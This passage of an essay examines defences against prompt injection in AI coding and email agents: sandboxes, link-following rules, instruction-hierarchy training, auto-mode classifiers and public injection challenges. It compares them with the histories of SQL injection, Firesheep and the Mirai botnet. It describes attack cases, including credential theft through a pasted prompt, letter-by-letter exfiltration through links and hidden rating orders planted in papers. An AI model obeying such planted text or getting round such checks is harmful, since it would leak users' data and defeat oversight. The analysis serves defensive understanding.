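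These were ordinary bugs that could be fixed in ordinary ways. Full disclosure is less effective against prompt injection because a vendor may have no fix to release. Willison (2026) noted that Microsoft still had no fix for the whole class of attack when Måløy published the self-copying instructions for Word. Builders have instead developed ways to make injection harder or less damaging.

### Isolation

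Isolation limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox for a coding agent needs to restrict both file access and network access. If the agent can read only certain folders but can contact any website, it can still send out their contents. If it can contact only approved websites but can edit any file, it may be able to change the system to remove the network limit.

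Credentials need separate treatment because an agent often has to use a service without being trusted with the password. In Claude Code's web version, a program outside the sandbox checks each request to the code repository and then attaches the real token. The agent can therefore publish its changes to the approved branch without ever holding a token it could leak.

Isolation works regardless of what causes the harm, so it protects against accidental destruction, malicious packages and agents that exceed their instructions, as well as theft by prompt injection. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a routine task but also told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee pasted it in, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Training the model to distrust text from strangers would have done little to stop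 this, because the request came from its own user. A sandbox that kept out the credentials or blocked the connection would have prevented the theft.

Isolating an agent makes it less useful. Code that Claude runs in a container on Anthropic's servers can't access files on the user's computer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so it didn't work when that machine failed to start. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

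Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, asked 33 current and former users of sandboxes for coding agents what had given them trouble. Eight mentioned network connections, eight mentioned setting up all their tools and logins again, and seven mentioned sharing files with the rest of the computer. Prasakis then tested five sandboxes for Macs on 23 features related to these complaints. Prasakis's own sandbox, SideKernel, and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, while the other three each had 12. Choosing the tests gave Prasakis an advantage, but the gap suggests that some of what users lose in a sandbox is due to unfinished engineering rather than to isolation itself.

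Isolation also leaves gaps. An agent can still wreck everything in the folder it is working on, or misuse a destination that the sandbox has to allow. Cowork's sandbox permitted connections to Anthropic's own servers because Claude couldn't run without them. An outsider showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's account key and have it upload the user's documents to the attacker's account. The sandbox let the upload through because it went to an approved address. Anthropic now rejects any key except the one issued for the current session.

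Anthropic observes that the standard components in its sandboxes held up well, but a filter it had written itself failed. This is a problem for builders who like to write their own tools. Buying a sandbox may not solve it either. Willison (2026) complains that sellers rarely document their products well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

### Rules that break the trifecta

A design rule can remove one part of the lethal trifecta from an agent, so that no instruction, however persuasive, can make it complete a data theft. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part to remove. Builders can do this by restricting the agent's network access or by applying a rule to a single tool.

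The Claude chat app has a tool for opening web pages. An attacker who controls a page could try to make Claude open an address with the user's private details written into it, which would deliver the details to the site's owner. Anthropic restricted the tool to addresses that the user had typed or that had come from Claude's search tool, so the software would refuse to open a new address built around stolen data.

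The rule had an exception for links on pages that Claude had already opened. Ayush Paul found that a site could offer a separate link for every letter of the alphabet and persuade Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic said it already knew of the problem, and it then removed the exception. The tighter rule makes Claude less useful for research, which normally involves following links from one page to the next.

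Rules of this kind help prevent theft but do little against other harm, such as a planted instruction to give the user a false summary. They can also be hard to apply in practice. The booking company's agent could read public bug reports in a sandbox that has no database password and connects only to the site that hosts the company's code. But anyone can open an account on most such sites, so the agent could still publish private code there unless the company also restricted which projects the agent could write to.

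### Models that resist instructions

AI companies also train models to rank instructions by their source. In this approach, known as an instruction hierarchy, a developer's instructions take priority over a user's, and text from a web page or email should have no authority. The model still reads everything as one sequence of text, so it follows the ranking only because it was trained to.

Builders have tested defences against prompt injection in public for some time. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest with $10,000 in prizes, in which teams attacked language models and their defences. One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, had instruction-hierarchy training. The defences included a filter for suspicious text, a detector that examined the model's internal activity, and a second model acting as judge. Teams earned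 extra points for beating combinations of model and defence that few other teams beat.

Training has improved since then. On one benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, according to Anthropic. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, they succeeded 5–6% of the time. Simple repetition could account for the whole increase. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one in 100 would succeed

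1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

of the time, which is more than Anthropic measured. An attacker may therefore need patience more than skill.

A resistant model is most useful where the other defences would ruin the product, as with an email assistant that needs all three parts of the trifecta, because the training doesn't remove any tools. But a model trained this way may refuse or ignore something legitimate, and the training doesn't guarantee protection.

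Anthropic built auto mode so that people could leave Claude Code working without constant permission prompts while a check outside the main model still looked for harmful actions. A classifier examines each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. A separate check scans incoming text for planted instructions and adds a warning before Claude reads it. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

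Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode for two weeks with artificial examples. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more information about each project, such as whether its repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks were new to Anthropic, so memorising old attacks doesn't fully explain the improvement. At Gusto, the payroll company, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic treats this as a sign that auto mode works without slowing people down, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

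### What 6,000 emails tested

The evidence most appealing to the optimists comes from Irarrázaval's challenge, in which about 6,000 emails failed to get the secrets out of an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent, Fiu, had only about 15 lines of security instructions when Irarrázaval posted its address on Hacker News in February 2026. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders arrived in three days. People posed as administrators, auditors and Fiu's future self.

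This is good evidence that a strong model with simple instructions can resist the attacks a curious amateur is likely to try. Many inventive participants competed for a prize that eventually reached $1,000. Early on, a commenter on Hacker News guessed that such attacks were "way harder than most people think", but added that prompt injection wasn't solved. The results supported that guess for attacks on that particular setup.

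But the setup also helped Fiu. According to the rules on the challenge's site, hackmyclaw (2026), the agent had instructions not to reply without its owner's approval. A participant's email therefore had to make Fiu both reveal the secrets and send an unapproved reply. Most participants got no answer, so they couldn't learn from attempts that almost worked or gain the agent's trust over several messages. Irarrázaval thought 20 emails back and forth would be more dangerous than 20 variations sent at once.

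Fiu also had plenty of warning. After a few hundred attacks, it started skipping emails that looked like more of them, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. When someone congratulated it on the challenge's popularity, it replied that the compliment might be an attempt to build rapport. A real attacker's email would arrive among ordinary messages, when the agent had no such reason to be suspicious. An assistant that skips mail also isn't doing its job, so Fiu may have gained some of its security by being less useful, and the challenge didn't measure usefulness.

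Irarrázaval said he would like to test weaker models, and suspected that using Opus 4.6 was the main reason for the result. Many hobbyists choose a cheaper model for an agent that reads email all day, and 15 lines of instructions may not protect them as well.

### What 720 attempts tested

Anthropic commissioned a more systematic injection test for auto mode. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, attacked the versions of coding agents available on 17 July 2026, using 72 scenarios it kept from Anthropic. An attempt counted as successful if it caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

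The models resisted prompt injection nearly as well without auto mode. In bypass mode, which has no extra safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If three models each faced 720 attempts, that would be two successes in 2,160. A fall from two to zero with auto mode is too small to show that it made any difference to prompt injection, though Anthropic has other evidence that auto mode catches dangerous commands.

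The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automated checks. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time when Codex's own automatic reviewer was on, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a newer reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results. The attacks weren't weak, since nearly a fifth of them worked on a leading model.

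Zero successes rule out a high success rate for attacks like those in the test, but not a different attack that works nearly every time. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older model, so nobody in this test was looking for weaknesses specific to the new ones. An attacker who wanted to rob Claude Code users in August would have practised on the version those users were running.

The test also left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Trajectory Labs used the same browser tools for both companies' models instead. The finished products could be safer than the test suggests, but they could also be more exposed to attacks nobody had tried.

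### Nearly solved, or only harder

Some of Claude Code's developers spoke as though prompt injection was nearly solved. Before the results came out, Cat Wu said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After they were published, Thariq Shihipar joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Their colleague Boris Cherny said Opus 5 was Anthropic's hardest model yet to prompt inject.

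Willison wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. Trajectory Labs is a separate company, and Anthropic didn't see its scenarios, but Anthropic paid for the test and published the result. Willison worried about a malicious package whose instructions look like normal setup steps, because he couldn't see how auto mode would tell the difference. He planned to put more effort into running agents without data or tools that could cause harm if someone misdirected the agents. Later that month, Rehberger reported his successful attack on auto mode.

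Much of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. A builder who thinks about averages can point to a large drop in successful attacks, which benefits everyone who runs an agent. A Hacker News commenter took this view, comparing prompt injection to warnings about a home server that had received no attack attempts in 15 years and noting the difference between "possible and probable". Security specialists think about the best attack available, because once someone finds it, others can copy it. The home server's record is also less reassuring for an agent that many thousands of people run in the same form.

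Anthropic's engineers are more cautious in writing than the product team was in conversation. They say that defences in the model will never be completely effective and can't be the only protection. Even in its announcement of auto mode, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's written advice on whether to rely on the model alone is fairly close to Willison's.

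Builders outside Anthropic aren't uniformly confident either. Yegge is a great enthusiast who builds tools for running many coding agents at once, but in *Agentic Security* (2026), a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, he told the audience that its real title was "Be Scared". He had asked Claude Fable to improve the security of a game he had worked on for 30 years, then ran a Snyk scanner that reported 241 vulnerabilities. Snyk had bought his conference ticket. Asked about prompt injection, he said he had no good answers.

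Yegge also had an explanation for why builders let security slide. At Google, he had seen that programmers fix a bug if they hear about it while writing code, but gradually lose interest if time passes and nobody complains. This habit works for most bugs, since a bug that bothers nobody may not matter. But a security flaw can bother nobody for years and still be open to attack. He pointed out that his audience had chosen to attend a security talk, and he worried more about the people who hadn't.

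### A preference for autonomy

The defences that AI companies promote most heavily tend to let agents do more, which is easier to advertise than removing a tool from an agent. Anthropic introduced its sandbox as a way to increase both security and autonomy, and reported that it reduced permission prompts by 84%. The company presented auto mode as a way to let Claude work for hours, and said that business customers who adopted it produced about 25% more code submissions, though keener users may have adopted it first.

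Defaults vary between companies. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI came with their own sandboxes, while Claude Code's users had to turn one on. Another agent, Hermes, enforces twelve absolute prohibitions even in bypass mode, and fixes the bypass setting at startup so that planted instructions can't change it later. The prohibitions barely reduce the agent's autonomy because they cover only a short list of actions.

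Prasakis's survey suggests that many people who don't isolate their coding agents have never thought about doing so. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox and 35 had never used one. Of those 35, 21 said they had never considered it, and nine said the benefit didn't seem worth the effort. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts and Georgia Tech forums, and a third worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary developers may well be lower.

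Prasakis also listed more than 20 sandboxes, most of them open source, so a lack of available sandboxes can't explain those 21 answers. Incentives explain them only partly, because developers' own files and passwords are also at risk. The answers fit better with developers discounting the danger or never having heard of sandboxes. The nine who had weighed the effort may have chosen reasonably, depending on what their agents could access.

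People who did use sandboxes wanted them to be "nearly invisible", and Prasakis designed SideKernel accordingly. It shares the current folder with the agent automatically and leaves internet access on until someone turns it off. Prasakis accepts that an agent could destroy anything in that folder. A stricter design would give more protection, but only to people willing to put up with it.

The best argument for defences that preserve autonomy is that more developers run them. Suppose a strict sandbox would prevent every accidental deletion outside a project but only 38% of developers use it, while an automatic check prevents 80% and runs for everyone. If every developer faces the same risk, the sandbox would prevent 38% of these deletions overall and the check would prevent 80%. The check has less of an advantage against theft, because an attacker who learns to get past it can use the same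 method on everyone who relies on it.

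## How security came late to the early web and connected devices

Website builders in the 1990s and makers of cheap connected devices in the 2010s also left well-known risks unaddressed for years. They eventually addressed many of them, prompted by a new tool, a loss of their own or a vivid demonstration. These triggers can help test the three explanations for neglect.

### Card numbers came first

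In 1994 Netscape was giving away its web browser and hoping to sell the server software that websites run on. According to *TLS*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, Netscape needed people to shop online, but they were already worried about hackers and would not do so unless they felt safe sending a card number. The company brought in a respected cryptographer, Taher Elgamal, and developed Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Addresses that begin with "https" use SSL or its successor.

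Netscape (1994) announced the finished products that December, and co-founder Marc Andreessen said that "the Internet is now open for business." The company's ordinary server program cost $1,495, and the one with SSL cost $5,000.

Netscape was eight months old and its founders had enormous hopes for the web, but they put encryption in their first release because fear of card theft was keeping customers away. Builders can evidently be very optimistic about a technology and still deal early with a risk that hurts sales.

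The secure server cost more than three times as much, which made sense for a shop but not for a site where people only logged in to talk. SSL also protected a card number only on its way to the shop, not after the shop had stored it in a database.

### A flaw published with its remedy

On 25 December 1998, the hacker magazine Phrack published *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article by rain.forest.puppy that described an attack now known as SQL injection. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) identifies the writer as Jeff Forristal and calls the article the first public discussion of the attack.

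SQL is the language that programs use to give commands to a database. Many websites built these commands by pasting a visitor's input into a prepared sentence. In one of Forristal's examples, a site looks up the owner of a phone number:

`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=5551212`

The site supplies everything except the number. A visitor who types a second command after the number gets this:

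`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=5551212 select * from table1`

Microsoft's database accepted several commands on one line, so it ran both the site's command and the attacker's. If the site's command continued after the visitor's input, the attacker could add two hyphens to make the database ignore the rest of the line. The attacker didn't need a password because the site had already logged in to the database.

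A colleague of Forristal's reported this to Microsoft, which, according to the article, answered that it wasn't a problem. That reply is the closest thing to a builder's optimism in this episode, but the only descriptions of it come from the people complaining about it.

The article also explained how to prevent the attack. A site could check that a phone number contained only digits, or double any quotation marks in the input. The best option was to pass the input as a parameter. In a parameterized query, the database receives the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately. Because it has already parsed the command, it treats the text as a value to look up, even if the text reads like a command.

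Many builders did not use this remedy. *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) describes how Forristal used SQL to break into a site for security enthusiasts through its forum software. About a decade after the Phrack article, the Pwnie Awards, which security researchers give for notable successes and failures, cited reports that automated SQL injection had compromised more than half a million websites. In 2009 US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez with using SQL injection to break into the payment processor Heartland and other companies and steal over 130 million card numbers.

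The lack of a defence doesn't explain such a long delay well, but the defence, passing input as parameters, wasn't always the easy option. PHP, a popular language for small websites, had no standard MySQL functions that supported parameters until 2004. A beginner following a typical tutorial would put the user's input directly into the database command, and it would work.

From late 2004, the card companies' security standard required merchants to guard against injection, so a shop that ignored the problem risked penalties. Web frameworks also began to write parameterized queries automatically, which protected developers who had never heard of the attack. OWASP still ranked injection of all kinds first among web application risks in 2017, and third in 2021.

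### Shipping on Tuesday

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that insecurity owed at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology. As part of this argument, he explained why a company might sensibly release a product before securing it.

Software becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, because they can exchange files and buy compatible programs. It costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy, and customers find it expensive to switch. Together these features tend to give most of a market to one company, often the one that grew fastest. Anderson summed up software companies' resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He called this "perfectly rational behaviour" in such markets, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

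A new platform also has to get other companies to write programs for it. Strict access controls make their work harder, so the platform's owner has a reason to leave the controls out and let users deal with the consequences. On this account, "move fast and break things" describes what the market rewards, and a pessimist running the same company would have acted much the same way.

In January 2002 Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security. Within weeks, the company stopped new work on Windows while thousands of its engineers took security training and searched the existing code for flaws.

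Microsoft had commercial reasons to change its priorities when the memo was written. The Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through its web server software in 2001, and Gartner, a firm that advises corporate buyers, had told companies hit by both to look at competing products. Microsoft had also already won the market for desktop computers, so it had less to gain from speed than in 1995 and more to lose if large customers left. The timing fits Anderson's argument, so the memo doesn't prove that culture matters, even though the head of the company changed its priorities and engineers followed.

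Gates's memo was slow to affect users. In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected large numbers of Windows computers. Windows XP came with a firewall that could have protected many of them, but Microsoft had left it off by default. The company turned it on in an update in August 2004, more than two and a half years after the memo.

### Firesheep

When someone logs in to a website, the site sends their browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser returns with every later request. Whoever holds the cookie can act as that user. In his post *Firesheep* (2010), the programmer Eric Butler complained that sites commonly encrypted the password but sent the cookie unencrypted. Anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy it.

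Butler called this a problem that people had "talked about to death". He released a free Firefox extension that showed the name and photo of each exposed person nearby. Double-clicking on a person logged the user in as them. Fratto (2010), in *Releasing Firesheep*, reports that he installed the extension and took over his wife's Facebook session in three minutes. Fratto thought Butler had meant well but should not have released it.

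In *Firesheep*, a talk that December, Butler and Gallagher (2010) counted 919,997 downloads of their tool. They were pleased that the public was briefly thinking about security, but annoyed by much of the coverage. Some news outlets told readers in headlines to avoid open Wi-Fi, and antivirus companies began treating Firesheep itself as the threat. Esguerra, co-writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, put the responsibility on websites that didn't encrypt their users' communications.

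By 2010, encryption had been available as a defence for 16 years, and large sites' occasional objection that encrypting every page would need too much computing power was weak. Google had switched Gmail to full encryption by default that January without needing any extra machines. Its engineer Adam Langley reported that encryption accounted for less than 1% of the processor load on the servers involved.

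Facebook offered its users full encryption in January 2011, three months after Firesheep, and Twitter followed in March. People who never opened their settings remained exposed until encryption became the default, which happened in early 2012 at Twitter and in 2013 at Facebook. Facebook took longer partly because outside developers had to convert the games and other programs they ran inside the site.

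Firesheep took an attack that experts already knew about and made it easy and public. Companies that had thought few people would bother to steal cookies now had evidence that they were wrong, while those that had always known, but had nothing to lose as long as the victims didn't complain, now faced bad publicity. Either could have changed a company's behaviour, so the response fits both optimism and poor incentives. The public record doesn't show which was more common inside these companies.

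### What free certificates changed

To use HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a file in which a trusted organisation vouches for the site's identity. For years, most owners of small sites had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. In December 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public, with software that could install and renew them automatically.

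When Let's Encrypt opened, 21 years after Netscape's announcement, about 40% of the pages Firefox users loaded used HTTPS. The share rose to 58% by June 2017 and 81% by February 2020.

This is the best evidence in the web's history that people were waiting for a better tool, though browser companies were also pressing websites to encrypt. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. The share of encrypted pages was already rising by about one percentage point a month before most of that pressure began, so the labels can't explain the whole increase. Let's Encrypt can't explain it all either, because the figures count page loads and so depend heavily on a few very large sites that could always afford a certificate.

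Free certificates also complicate the distinction between tools and incentives. The owner of a gardening blog gains almost nothing from encrypting it, and had no more reason to do so in 2016 than in 2010. But by 2016 encryption took a few minutes and cost nothing, so a weak reason was enough. A weak reason may also be enough for people to use sandboxes for coding agents if the sandboxes are "nearly invisible", as users asked.

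### When someone else pays

Anderson's other argument concerns who suffers when security fails. He had studied cash machine fraud. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

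The countries differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But it is hard to believe that British bankers were more optimistic by nature than American ones. Anderson's general rule was to expect trouble wherever the party that can protect a system isn't the one that suffers when it fails.

He also borrowed an example from the economist Hal Varian. A computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but wouldn't pay even $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon. Varian proposed charging the network operators that carried the attack traffic, because they could then put pressure on their customers.

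### Sixty-two passwords

Fifteen years later, attackers did to cameras and video recorders what Varian had described for computers. The devices became part of Mirai, a botnet, which is a network of devices that an attacker has taken over and controls remotely. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of its activity.

A device infected with Mirai tried internet addresses more or less at random, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62. The list was mostly factory settings, such as "admin", "123456" and "888888". If a pair worked, the infected device reported it to a server, and another program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then began searching too.

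If a device used a login on the list, one visit had a 10 in 62 chance, or about 16%, of including it. But infected devices never stopped searching. After ten independent visits, the chance of a successful login would be

1 − (52/62)^10 ≈ 83%.

On 1 August 2016, Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The botnet settled at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September, then briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, after one group of attackers added an exploit for a flaw in home routers. By late February 2017, it was down to about 100,000.

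The attackers used these devices to flood websites with traffic. In September they hit Krebs on Security, the site of security journalist Brian Krebs, with 623 gigabits per second, the largest attack the site had recorded. On 21 October they attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and others. Most of the devices were weak individually, and much of the attacks' force came from the number of devices.

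Default passwords were already a known weakness. An earlier botnet called Carna had used them to take over about 420,000 devices. Manufacturers could have given each device its own password, printed on a label, without any new technology. They published little about the danger, so it is hard to establish what they believed about it, but they had certainly dealt with price and ease of setup first.

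Bruce Schneier applied the economic argument to Mirai in an October 2016 essay, collected in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "economics of security"*. Owners of hijacked video recorders had bought them cheaply, found that they still worked, and had never met Krebs. The manufacturers were now selling newer models to people who cared about price and features. Schneier compared the insecurity to pollution, because the people who suffered from it took no part in the sale. He concluded that the market could not fix the problem and governments would have to.

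The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagreed. It argued that companies don't want a reputation for selling insecure products, and noted that the maker of webcams used in the Mirai attacks had voluntarily recalled millions of devices. That company did respond to publicity, much as Facebook did after Firesheep. But a recall works only if owners send back a camera that still seems fine, and other manufacturers whose devices were in the botnet got far less attention.

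The devices were harder to repair than they would have been to secure in the first place. Restarting one removed Mirai but left the same password, so another infected device could soon reinfect it. Schneier wrote that the only way to update many of these products was to throw them away and buy new ones. But Deutsche Telekom, whose customers' routers went down in the November attack, could update them remotely and did so quickly. Antonakakis and colleagues found that infections on the network of Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5% between September and February, which suggests that some network operators had stepped in, roughly as Varian had wanted.

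### Rules for connected devices

Britain's product security rules took effect on 29 April 2024, seven and a half years after the attack on Dyn. They ban easily guessed default passwords and passwords shared across a product line. Manufacturers must also say how to report a flaw and how long they will provide security updates, though the rules set no minimum period. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

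The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers software as well as devices. It became law in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning about it. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, products must have secure default settings, and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

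These laws change the incentives directly, because a manufacturer can now lose money over an attack on somebody it has never dealt with. It is too early to know how much they will reduce such attacks. Old devices can stay in use for a decade, and people can still import cheap cameras from sellers that regulators will struggle to reach.

Regulation can also slow repairs. *Security and the Internet of Things*, a 2017 essay from Schneier on Security, contrasts two ways of keeping products safe. Makers of aircraft and medical devices try to get everything right before release, through testing and official approval. Software companies release early and fix problems quickly. Schneier mentions medical systems whose owners couldn't install security patches because patching would have invalidated the approval. He still favoured regulation, but wanted it to leave room for fast repairs.

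### How far the comparison reaches agents

People often compare AI agents with the early web. In *We Knew It Was Coming*, Martens (2026) quotes a security researcher who jokingly compared hacking agents today to hacking in the 1990s. Martens argues that builders know the lessons of that decade well, but companies still gain from releasing quickly and don't give executives bonuses for preventing breaches. When a breach does happen, he writes, customers and other outsiders bear much of the harm.

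This repeats Anderson's argument, which fits parts of the agent industry. AI companies compete for users who may be reluctant to switch later, and they want outside developers to build tools for their agents. MCP first appeared without a login system, which made it easier for those developers to adopt. Martens is less convincing about what ended the earlier cycle. He credits a shift towards monitoring running systems, which is close to what his employer, Upwind, sells, but automatic parameters, free certificates and a firewall on by default didn't depend on monitoring.

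The incentives also differ. A hijacked camera keeps working for its owner, but an agent that deletes a database usually hurts the person running it. Agent companies mostly depend on subscribers, who can cancel after a bad experience, whereas a camera maker may never hear from its customer again. The comparison with Mirai therefore works better for an agent that leaks a stranger's messages than for one that wipes its owner's files. If builders also neglect the risk to owners' files, the economics of pollution won't explain it.

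OpenClaw's optional login closely resembled a default password, and the project's maintainers fixed the problem within about two weeks of describing it. Prompt injection is more like SQL injection, which Willison named it after. In both attacks, a program treats a stranger's text as instructions. Unlike prompt injection, SQL injection had a remedy that Forristal could publish along with the attack.

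Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, reports that nobody can yet do the same for prompt injection, because a model may still obey text that software has marked as data. In Rescorla's example, a user asks a model to rate a paper from one to ten, but the paper contains a hidden order to always rate it a ten. In 2025 a researcher found hidden prompts like this in 18 papers on a public research site.

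Passing a visitor's text to a database as a parameter works as a defence because the database can store the text without understanding it. A model rating a paper has to understand the text, so developers can't simply isolate it. Some newer defences assume that an attacker will fool the model, and restrict what the model can do afterwards. They can stop it from sending out private files but, as Rescorla points out, not from giving a bad paper a score of ten.

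Anderson used a simple calculation to show why attackers have the advantage when there is no general remedy. Suppose a program has a million flaws, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find

1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 flaw.

A defender who spends ten million hours on testing, 10,000 times as many as the attacker, finds thousands of flaws but has only about a 1% chance of finding the one the attacker found. (Anderson put the chance at 10%, but his own figures give about 1%.)

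He listed some possible solutions. A single fix might remove a whole class of flaws, as parameterized queries do for SQL injection. Designers might also make the part of the system that has to be secure small enough for testers to find nearly all its flaws. Prompt injection has no such single fix, so builders have to rely mainly on keeping that part small, for example by storing passwords in a small program outside the sandbox. AI tools that search for flaws could give defenders far more testing hours, but they could do the same for attackers.

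The history of the web is therefore a poor guide to how quickly prompt injection will go away. Website builders were slow to use a remedy they already had, but agent builders are still looking for one, so it is harder to blame agent builders' optimism for the flaw itself. They can still be blamed for giving an agent exposed to prompt injection more access than it needs, because the idea of limiting access is at least as old as SSL.

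Agents have one clear advantage over cameras because their makers can update them quickly. When a company improves a model on its own servers, everyone who uses that model gets the improvement at once. A change of default, such as Anthropic's switch to auto mode, can reach most users within days. Software that people install and maintain themselves changes more slowly, and many exposed copies of OpenClaw were still running old versions after the maintainers had released a fix.

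Quick updates can also encourage builders to put off security work, because a fault seems less serious if they can repair it next week. Schneier described that approach as suitable where mistakes are survivable. It suits a coding agent that produces ugly code better than one that leaks passwords. Attackers can also use the update system itself. The November version of Mirai spread through the system that internet providers used to manage routers remotely, and the attacker in the Cline incident put OpenClaw on developers' computers through an ordinary release.

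### Pressure on agent builders in late 2026

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to commercial software that people install, which appears to include most coding agents sold in the EU. The duty to report attacks already covers products that were on the market before the duty began, so an agent's developer may have to tell the authorities within a day if attackers are using a flaw in the agent. The Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially and puts lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects. A hobbyist's agent could therefore escape most of the rules even if thousands of people install it.

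A second European law, a new directive on defective products, treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. People will be able to claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted data without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The L0pht hackers asked the US Senate for roughly this kind of liability in 1998.

The directive's new liability will be strongest for accidental deletion, which builders already tend to notice, and weaker for theft, because it covers the destruction of data but not mere copying. European privacy law does apply to leaks, but its main duties fall on the organisation that holds the data, which is often the agent's user and not its developer. Even for deletion, the directive covers only private individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the car rental businesses that lost their bookings at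 PocketOS couldn't have claimed under it.

Law can influence developers only if they pay attention to it. Some of the IBM developers already considered regulation when they ranked risks, but a start-up with five employees may take longer to notice it.

Standards give developers and buyers a common set of terms. Trent (2026), in *We Are Building AI Agents Faster Than We Can Secure Them*, notes that prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, ranks third. OWASP also published a separate list for agents in late 2025, which ranks the hijacking of an agent's goal first. These lists are voluntary, and injection stayed near the top of OWASP's list for websites for many years after developers widely knew how to prevent it.

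Corporate buyers could put more pressure on vendors, as they did when they threatened to leave Microsoft. So far, many seem more eager to adopt agents than to question them. Trent cites a Cisco report in which most organisations planned to deploy agents but only a minority felt ready to secure them. Employees can also set up agents without asking anyone, or find them built into software the company has already approved. The security team may then hear about an agent only after people depend on it, when the team has little power to demand changes from the vendor.

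Buyers also have trouble judging how secure a product is. Anderson illustrated this with a market of 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $2,000. At that price, people with good cars won't sell, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. A company that spends a year making its agent safer faces the same problem if customers can't see the improvement.

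A survey by Harness, a company that sells tools to software teams, suggests that teams often can't tell whether their agents are secure. Kelly (2026), in *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering*, reports that 87% of the engineering teams surveyed had experienced an "agent-related security event" in the past year. Three-quarters were confident that their agents were secure from end to end, yet 88% of those teams had experienced such an event. These figures imply a rate of about 84% among the remaining teams.

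Harness benefits from alarming results, and an "event" could be anything from a blocked command to a stolen database. Some teams may also have become confident because they had an incident and fixed the cause. Still, a team's confidence was no guide to whether it had avoided trouble. Harness also found that 77% believed they had a complete list of the agents, MCP servers and models they used, but only 44% could verify it.

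A buyer can put useful terms in a contract without judging an agent's overall security. The card companies listed particular protections and made shops responsible for having them, without trying to measure how careful each shop was. A company buying an agent could similarly require that it run in a sandbox by default, that its credentials expire quickly, and that the host keep deleted data for a few days. Any vendor could show that it had met those terms, even while prompt injection remained unsolved.
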